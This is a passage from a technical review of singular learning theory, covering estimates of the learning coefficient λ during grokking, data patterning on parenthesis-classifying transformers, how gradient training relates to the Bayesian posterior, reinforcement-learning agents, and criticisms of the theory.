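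Their own measurements limit this explanation further. In networks of different widths that all generalised, the final estimate of λ rose in proportion to the width. For the explanation to hold, the number of neurons in use would have to grow with the width while staying below about a third of the total. As they stand, the formulas don't establish which solution has the lower λ.

### λ during grokking

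Measurements of λ during training support the expected order more directly. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with $p = 53$ and 1,024 hidden neurons from 100 random seeds, and estimated λ throughout training using only the training data. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimate of λ rose to a peak, then fell while accuracy on questions outside the training data climbed sharply. The same pattern appeared with other primes, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay.

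They also tracked the average curvature of the loss, which peaked and fell along with λ until the network had generalised. The curvature then began to rise again while λ kept falling to a plateau. The solution was becoming sharper in the directions that mattered but more degenerate overall, so curvature alone would not have shown the continued fall in complexity.

These estimates are only useful for comparison. When Cullen and colleagues measured the same trained model with different sampler settings, the results varied by orders of magnitude, so they kept the settings fixed. Even with fixed settings, the step size and the pull towards the starting point can affect the sampler differently at different times if the scale of the weights changes during training. The estimator also assumes that the network is at a local minimum, which may not be true in the middle of grokking. The fall in λ is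 therefore good evidence that the geometry of the loss changed, but weaker evidence of how much it changed.

Cullen and colleagues distinguish training time from sample size. The training set stays the same during grokking, so $\Delta\lambda\log n$ does not grow. λ can at most indicate which solution the posterior prefers for that dataset. When training moves to the general solution depends on the optimiser, including how quickly it escapes the memorising solution.

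At very large $n$, the posterior favours the solution with the lower λ only if the losses are exactly equal. Suppose the rule has a λ that is lower by 1,000 but gives the correct answers a probability of 99%, while the memorising solution gives them almost 100%. The difference in loss is about 0.01 nats per observation, so $R$ is 100,000. The rule has the lower free energy until about 1.4 million observations of the same training questions, after which the memorising solution does.

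With squared error, a network can reach its targets exactly, so two solutions can have equal loss. With the logarithmic loss used for classification, finite logits never give the correct answer a probability of exactly 1, so two solutions with perfect accuracy will usually have slightly different losses. Which loss is lower depends partly on how large each solution's weights can grow under weight decay.

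### Changing the data to change λ

λ also depends on the distribution of the training data, so researchers can try to change which of two equally accurate solutions a network learns. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this on small transformers that classify strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In a balanced string, every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one later on.

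Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Nested accepts only properly balanced strings, while Equal-Count accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses, including ")(". The training data leave out all the strings on which the rules disagree. Wang and Murfet tested networks on these strings. A network that follows Nested scores close to 1, and one that follows Equal-Count scores close to 0.

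They first measured how giving more weight to a training string $x$ would change λ for each solution. They call this the susceptibility, $\chi_x$. To favour Nested, the data should raise λ for Equal-Count and lower it for Nested. If the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equal in overall size, the smallest change in the data that does this adjusts the weight of each string in proportion to

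$$\chi_x^{\text{Equal-Count}} - \chi_x^{\text{Nested}}.$$

Two types of string stood out in measurements on 30 networks, and both rules correctly reject them. The first type would be balanced without the two extra closing parentheses at its end, and giving it more weight raised λ for Nested. The second type has two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and closing parentheses tend to outnumber opening ones as you read along the string. It had high susceptibility for Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each type to make two new training sets, Almost Nested and Almost Equal, and trained 100 networks on each new set and 100 on the original.

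| Training data | Change in estimated λ | Mean score on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | higher for Nested, almost unchanged for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | lower for both, especially Nested | 0.497 |

On Almost Nested, every network learned Equal-Count. Almost Equal shifted the balance towards Nested. The researchers had intended it to do so by raising λ for Equal-Count, but λ fell for both solutions, and fell most for Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added strings changed the data too much for a calculation that assumes very small changes.

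In both cases, the networks moved towards the solution whose λ had fallen relative to the other, as predicted from the posterior, even though they were produced by ordinary gradient training. However, the added strings also change the gradients, and so may change how quickly each rule develops. In the Markov chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, a change in that speed was enough to change the outcome. The parentheses experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of λ.

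The original dataset also produced a mixture of both rules. If the losses and constants were equal and there were 100,000 samples, a gap of 1 in λ would give odds of 100,000 to 1. A posterior with appreciable weight on both rules would therefore need either almost identical values of λ or a difference in the constants that happened to cancel the gap. Perhaps more likely, random initialisation and the order of the data determined which rule many of these networks learned.

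### Whether the simplest fit is the intended rule

The parentheses task shows why a low λ does not guarantee the intended behaviour. If the designer wants the network to recognise balanced strings, Equal-Count is a shortcut that works on all the training data and fails outside it. Adding correctly labelled strings made every network learn the shortcut. The intended rule stayed the same, but the added strings made it more complex relative to the shortcut.

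Levine points out that nothing in the theory implies that the selected solution is the intended one. λ contains information about questions missing from the data only to the extent that the network's architecture links them to questions in the data. In modular addition, researchers know the correct answers to the withheld questions and can check that the later solution gives them. Without those answers, a fall in λ would not show whether the network had found the intended rule or a simple substitute.

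In 2026, Levine posed the open problem of whether the simplest solution must use a mechanism that people can recognise, even when every solution is correct on every possible input. The problem uses the same type of network as Cullen and colleagues, but with the loss averaged over all $p^2$ questions. An exact fit then adds correctly in every case, so the solutions can differ only in how they add.

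For odd $p$ and at least $2p-1$ hidden neurons, there are exact fits made of Fourier components. Each contributing neuron in these fits uses a single frequency $k$. Its first lookup table is a constant plus a combination of $\cos(2\pi ka/p)$ and $\sin(2\pi ka/p)$, and its second has the same form with $b$ in place of $a$. An exact fit needs every frequency, so the neurons together must cover them all.

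Levine asks for a proof or refutation of the claim that, among exact fits in a fixed closed ball of weight settings around such a fit, all those with the lowest local λ have this single-frequency form, ignoring neurons that contribute nothing. The general formulas of Cullen and colleagues cannot settle this because they assume neurons have no special relationships, while the Fourier solutions are highly structured.

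The smallest case Levine suggests is $p = 5$ with nine hidden neurons. This network has 135 weights, and an exact fit must match 125 output values, five for each of the 25 questions. One approach is to use the symmetries of the Fourier fits to classify the most degenerate solutions. Another is to use computer algebra to search for an exact fit that has an equal or lower λ but does not use single frequencies. If one exists, a network could have the lowest possible λ and add every pair correctly, but use a mechanism that researchers looking for Fourier components would not recognise.

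## Whether gradient training follows the Bayesian pattern

Watanabe's theorem describes how the posterior spreads over all weight settings after $n$ samples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, repeatedly updates a single weight setting using the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data. The result of training can depend on the starting weights and the order of the samples, neither of which affects the posterior. In Filan's interview, Murfet says nobody has rigorously justified applying predictions about the posterior to SGD. Researchers assume the two processes are similar and then check by experiment.

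### What could play the part of n

The obvious substitute for $n$ is the number of samples the network has processed, which Elliott and colleagues calculate by multiplying the batch size by the number of steps. This count ignores the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If we halve the learning rate, the network needs about twice as many samples to travel the same path, but the posterior for a given number of samples stays the same. The mismatch can be large. With 128 tasks, the regression network left the ridge solution about ten times later than even the largest possible difference in λ would allow.

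Repeated passes over the same data cause another problem because they do not increase $n$. Chen and colleagues trained polygon networks on 1,000 samples for 4,500 passes, or 4.5 million presentations, but $n$ was still 1,000. Counting every presentation as a new sample would raise the likelihood to the power 4,500. The posterior would then concentrate on the parameters that best fit those 1,000 samples, including their noise.

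Training time is no better as a substitute. Levine describes an exact solution by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli for linear networks that learn by gradient flow from whitened inputs. If the starting weights line up with the channels of the true map, each channel in a two-layer network grows independently. Its learned strength $a$ follows

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a),$$

where $s$ is the true strength and $\tau$ sets the unit of time. A channel that starts at a small strength $a_0$ stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly. It reaches half its final strength at

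$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\log\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}.$$

For the three channels in the earlier rank example, starting from $a_0 = 0.001$, this gives:

| Channel strength | Training time, in units of τ | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 467 |
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 1,363 |
| 0.1 | 23.0 | 14,358 |

Gradient training learns the channels in the same order as the posterior, but the weakest channel takes 3.7 times as long as the strongest in training and needs 31 times as much data in the posterior. Lowering the starting value from one thousandth to one millionth more than doubles all three training times.

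This network also trains on the population loss, which is equivalent to having infinite data. The posterior would then give no weight to any rank below 3, yet training still passes through the lower ranks in order. So learning simple solutions before complex ones isn't in itself evidence that a Bayesian complexity penalty is responsible.

### Gradient noise as temperature

Small batches make the gradient noisy, and noise can make training behave more like sampling. Adding Gaussian noise of fixed strength to every step gives Langevin dynamics, the method Lau and colleagues use to estimate λ. If the process runs long enough, and something like weight decay keeps the weights from drifting away, it visits regions in proportion to $e^{-\beta L}$ times a prior, with the inverse temperature β taking the place of $n$.

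The process can take a very long time to move from one valley to another, because it has to climb over the barrier between them. The typical wait grows roughly as $e^{\beta h}$ for a barrier of height $h$. With β = 10,000, a barrier of only 0.002 nats multiplies the wait by about 485 million. Each valley's share of the posterior does not depend on the height of the barrier.

The noise in ordinary training also differs from Langevin noise. Its strength and direction vary with the network's weights. If a network trained with squared error fits every training example exactly, every example's gradient is zero and the noise vanishes. *Almost Bayesian* (2025), which connects SGD to Bayesian learning through λ, notes that a common model of gradient noise requires quadratic minima. That model therefore cannot accurately describe training near degenerate minima.

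Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies the effect of steady noise after the loss has reached zero. In this model, β is one over the learning rate, and the network can drift among solutions with equal loss. Larsson finds that the drift favours solutions with lower λ, or with the same λ and higher multiplicity, and that the pull towards them strengthens as the network gets closer.

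For example, the loss $a^4b^2$ is zero on two lines: $b = 0$, where λ is 1/2, and $a = 0$, where λ is 1/4. Suppose the network starts at $a = 1$, $b = 0$. In Larsson's approximation, small fluctuations in $b$ push $a$ towards zero, until the network reaches the line $a = 0$ and stays there. With a learning rate of 0.001 and Larsson's assumed noise strength, this takes about 500,000 steps on average.

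The posterior favors the same solutions when loss is equal. This drift may help explain why λ estimates fell late in training in the cheese agents and during grokking, when performance on the training data was barely changing. But Larsson doesn't prove that the full process converges to the limit described, and the analysis leaves out networks with ReLU units and noise that varies in strength or direction. It also starts at zero loss, so it can't be used to predict when training will move to a more complex solution that fits better.

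### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

In their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, Chen and colleagues propose that if training moves a network from one solution to another, there is also a Bayesian phase transition from the first to the second at some sample size. They don't claim the reverse, because the posterior can move between regions even when training can't get from one to the other.

The hypothesis only requires the second solution's free energy to fall below the first's as the amount of data grows, even if a third solution's is far lower than both. It doesn't predict when training moves from the first to the second. Dynamical transitions lower the loss, so with equal constants, a crossing exists if λ rises and the ratio $R$ is above $e$. In practice, the hypothesis therefore mostly predicts that λ rises whenever training moves to a solution with lower loss.

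A transition that lowered both the loss and λ would be a counterexample unless the constants created a crossing. Grokking might qualify, since λ estimates fall as the network generalises. But Chen and colleagues count only moves between critical points as transitions, and it is unclear whether a network that has memorised its training data is near a critical point.

They tested the hypothesis on the polygon network with six features. In one set of runs, they started training near a square, with small random changes to the weights, so that the network would be likely to pass through solutions with high loss. In another, they started 400 runs from posterior samples drawn at $n = 100$. The loss tended to stay level near the values of known critical points and then drop suddenly. Altogether they list eight transitions in four sequences, the longest of which was:

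| Solution | Loss |
|---|---|
| Square with one corner switched off and two positive spare biases | 0.1528 |
| Square with one positive spare bias | 0.1042 |
| Pentagon | 0.0687 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.0618 |

The estimate of λ rose in all eight transitions. The last two steps in the table also occur in training in the order of their predicted critical sample sizes, about 380 and 1,600.

Chen and colleagues then checked for crossings using the losses, the prior terms and either exact or estimated values of λ. They found support for a Bayesian antecedent in six of the eight cases. The other two were inconclusive, and both were transitions between very degenerate squares, where the predicted crossing comes at such a small sample size that a minor error in λ or the constants could remove it. Without extra tuning, the estimator for λ gave negative values for some of these squares, although Chen and colleagues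 say the estimates are still in the correct order.

The starting points also weaken the evidence, because a network that starts at a very degenerate solution has little room to become more degenerate, so a rise in λ is less surprising. Also, fewer than ten of the 30 random seeds in one set of runs produced any transition.

The transition from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest one in the sampled posterior, never appeared in training. At 1,000 samples, the size of the training set, the hexagon held the largest share of the posterior. Yet the longest training sequence ended at the 5⁺-gon, which the formula does not predict to have the largest share at any sample size. Chen and colleagues suggest that the regions may be far apart or separated by a barrier, or that the transition is possible but rare.

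A flat region can also stop training. If the pentagon's unused arrow is short enough and its bias is negative enough, the sixth output is zero for every input, and the sixth feature has no effect on the other outputs. The gradient for that arrow and bias is then zero, so SGD cannot move them. A posterior sampler can move freely through the same region and reach parameters where a sixth corner starts to lower the loss.

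The evidence is less direct in larger networks. Murfet says that language models with about three million parameters go through four or five stages that are mostly invisible in the loss curve. He suspects that transitions in very large models usually affect only some of the weights and some of the data, while the rest of the network keeps learning other things.

### Free energy and waiting times

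If training behaves like a noisy process that has to cross barriers, free energy might predict how long a transition takes. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested this idea with a rule modelled on the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to its energy barrier. The proposed rule is

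$$r \propto e^{\beta_{\text{eff}}\,\Delta F},$$

where $r$ is the number of training steps between two solutions, $\Delta F$ is the difference in their free energies and $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ depends on settings such as the learning rate.

The first test used 500 networks trained on 40% of the possible questions in addition modulo 53. Only 168 of them grokked. For each of these, Lakkapragada estimated λ before and after grokking, calculated $\Delta F$ and plotted it against the logarithm of the waiting time. The fitted line sloped downwards but explained little of the variation. The analysis left out the 332 networks that had not grokked by the end of training, which may include the slowest ones.

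Lakkapragada counts the downward slope as agreement, but the formula gives an upward slope if $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is positive. The paper defines $\Delta F$ as the earlier free energy minus the later one and then describes it as negative, which would mean free energy rises when the network groks. The paper therefore leaves unclear which slope direction would have counted against the hypothesis.

In the second test, 60 polygon networks trained for 4,500 steps, and Lakkapragada identified transitions from sharp drops in a smoothed loss curve. The line sloped upwards this time, but downwards with a simpler method of finding the drops, so Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

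Even a clean result would have been hard to interpret, because the chemical law depends on the height of the barrier, whereas $\Delta F$ measures only the difference between the two ends of the path. Two transitions can have the same $\Delta F$ and very different barriers. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work.

The λ estimates behind $\Delta F$ are uncertain too. In a separate experiment, Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 data points and got estimates below half the degree. High powers of $x$ are almost indistinguishable on a short interval, and 500 points cannot determine 1,001 coefficients. Either would lower the estimates. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials equal there, but this cannot be the reason, because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical.

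### Agents that learn from rewards

Elliott and colleagues extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Each sample is an episode, and its loss is the best expected reward from the starting position minus the reward the agent earned. A policy's average loss is its regret, $G$. Earlier versions of the agent generated the episodes, so the researchers reweight each one by how much more or less likely it is under the policy they are evaluating.

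They define a posterior proportional to $e^{-nG_n(w)}$ times the prior, where $G_n$ is the reweighted average cost. Near a suitable local minimum $w_0$, they prove that

$$F_n = nG_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n + o_P(\log n).$$

The last term can grow with $n$, but more slowly than $\log n$. The main theorem assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds, for example, if each action has a fixed result and the network can represent an optimal policy. For a suboptimal policy, the theorem also requires a version of Watanabe's variance condition.

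The sample size has no natural scale here. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but doubles every regret, so $R$ halves and the posterior changes policies at a smaller sample size. Elliott and colleagues therefore make only a qualitative prediction, that training should move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

The cheese agents behaved this way. We can calculate the regret of each policy from the rules of the grid, ignoring the time limit. With α = 0.6 and a discount factor γ of 0.98, meaning that each extra step reduces the reward by 2%, the best possible average reward is 0.864. The regrets, next to the mean λ estimates, are:

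| Policy | Regret | Mean estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 0.513 | 28 |
| Head for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 0.373 | 126 |
| Go to the cheese wherever it is | 0 | 329 |

Each policy was also more general than the one before it. The first ignores where the mouse and the cheese are. The second reliably finds the cheese only when it lies on a shortest path to the corner, and the third always finds it. If training had stopped at the second stage, the agent would have looked competent whenever the cheese was in the corner and failed in most other cases.

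These figures don't show that training follows the posterior. On a plot of regret against λ, the corner policy lies above the straight line between the other two. With equal constants, the general policy would overtake the random one at about 5,000 episodes, when the corner policy would still be about 137 nats behind both. The posterior would therefore skip the corner policy, yet Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they produced the highest proportion of runs with all three stages. The discrepancy could be measurement error, because the corner policy would lead at some point if its λ were below about 110, which is well within the spread of the individual estimates.

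The researchers also trained agents with α between 0.4 and 0.7 and γ between 0.97 and 0.99. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, the agents always skipped the corner policy, and with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7 they sometimes did. The formula also predicts that skipping becomes more likely as α and γ rise. Part of the corner policy's advantage over random movement is that it wastes fewer steps when the cheese is in the corner. This matters less as α rises, because the cheese is there less often, and as γ approaches 1, because wasted steps reduce the discounted reward less.

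The timing did not fit as well. Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of gradient steps that agents took to move from the random policy to the corner policy as

$$-180.2 + 687.9\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma},$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.993. For γ = 0.98, this gives about 850 steps when α = 0.4 and 1,060 when α = 0.7. But the corner policy's advantage also grows over this range, from 0.116 to 0.151. With the same λ estimates, the predicted crossing falls from about 7,600 episodes to 5,600, so training changed policies later where the posterior would have changed sooner.

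### What the theory leaves unexplained

Even if SGD behaved exactly like posterior sampling, it would still be unclear why the solutions it tends to find work well on new data. This is the main objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023). As Lau and colleagues' lookup table showed, λ measures only how easily one particular network represents a function. The theory doesn't explain why the functions a network represents easily should describe real data well.

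Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials of degree up to four. A suitable arrangement of the parameters could give $x^2$ a lower λ than a simpler function that fits the data equally well. Such a model can meet the theory's assumptions and still generalise badly by ordinary standards. Skalse concludes that the theory's result on generalisation holds only relative to preferences built into the model. To explain why neural networks succeed, we would need to study how their parameters map to functions.

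In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with a very large number of parameters can generalise at all. He thinks the theory nearly answers this, apart from gaps such as the difference between SGD and the posterior. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. He agreed that the theory is far from answering this, but argued that it does reduce the question to why networks have low values of λ, and of a second coefficient, the singular fluctuation, on such data. Skalse accepted this as a real reduction but said the unanswered question was exactly the point of the criticism.

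Carroll called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to correlate with ordinary simplicity in real networks. Skalse expected this too, but replied that the correlation does not follow from the theory's mathematics. Another commenter thought the difference between SGD and sampling mattered more than many people realise because, without it, we cannot explain why networks sometimes memorise modular addition when a general solution is available. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* argued that Skalse's alternative also counts as learning theory for singular models, and that researchers could investigate how it relates to λ.

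Skalse's objection applies to the choice between general and specialised solutions. We can use the formula to compare two solutions once we know their losses and λ values, but it gives no reason to expect the general one to have the lower λ.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a different objection. It accepts that Watanabe's formula is correct in the limit of infinite data but argues that the formula's errors at realistic sample sizes could be enormous, perhaps exponentially large in the number of parameters. The formula also depends on exact degeneracy, whereas a direction may be only nearly flat, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' example of a single weight. This objection is weaker for the polygon network than for a language model, because the network has 18 parameters and researchers could check the formula by sampling its posterior, which nobody can do for a language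 model.

### Where training pauses

The training of a linear network stalls for long stretches at saddle points like those in the rank example. Wang and Murfet define the local λ only where no nearby parameter setting has a lower loss, so it is undefined at these saddle points.

The two-weight network that outputs $abx$ shows the problem. Suppose the correct multiplier is $s$, so that the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(ab-s)^2$. At $a = b = 0$ the gradient is zero, but giving both weights small values whose product has the same sign as $s$ lowers the loss. These settings make up half of any small neighbourhood of that point. They stay within the tolerance ε however small it is, so the volume within tolerance does not shrink to zero and has no rate of shrinkage to measure.

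"Opposing staircases", Levine's open problem about these saddles, also calls for a proof or refutation of the claim that the replacement for λ rises each time the loss falls. The candidate mentioned earlier counts only the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's. In the two-weight network, these settings have $|ab|$ below about $\varepsilon/|s|$, and their volume shrinks as $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the exponent is 1. At the solution $ab = s$, the exponent is 1/2, so the candidate falls as the network learns instead of rising.

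More generally, the candidate's exponent can never exceed 1 at any saddle. Near a saddle, the settings with higher loss and those with lower loss meet along a surface with one dimension fewer than the parameter space. The settings within ε of the saddle's loss include a layer around that surface, and the layer's thickness is at least proportional to ε, which limits the exponent to 1. For maps of rank 1, 2 and 3 with ten inputs and ten outputs, λ rises from 9.5 to 18 to 25.5, so the candidate cannot match it.

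We could instead hold the weights of the unlearned channels at zero. The saddle then becomes a minimum of a smaller model, and its λ rises with rank, as the theory predicts. Murfet describes a related quantity for large networks, in which λ is measured while only one part of the network can change. But we have to choose which weights to freeze, and a transformer may have no natural division like the channels of a linear network to guide that choice.

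The sampling estimator gives a number at any point, even where λ is undefined. Levine suggests running it along a simulated staircase as a first check, and Murfet reports that in deep linear networks the estimate jumps at transitions. At a saddle, though, the result depends on how strongly the sampler is pulled back to its starting point. If the pull is weak, the sampler can slide downhill and give too low an estimate. Some of the rising estimates in training runs may therefore come from points where Watanabe's λ is undefined.
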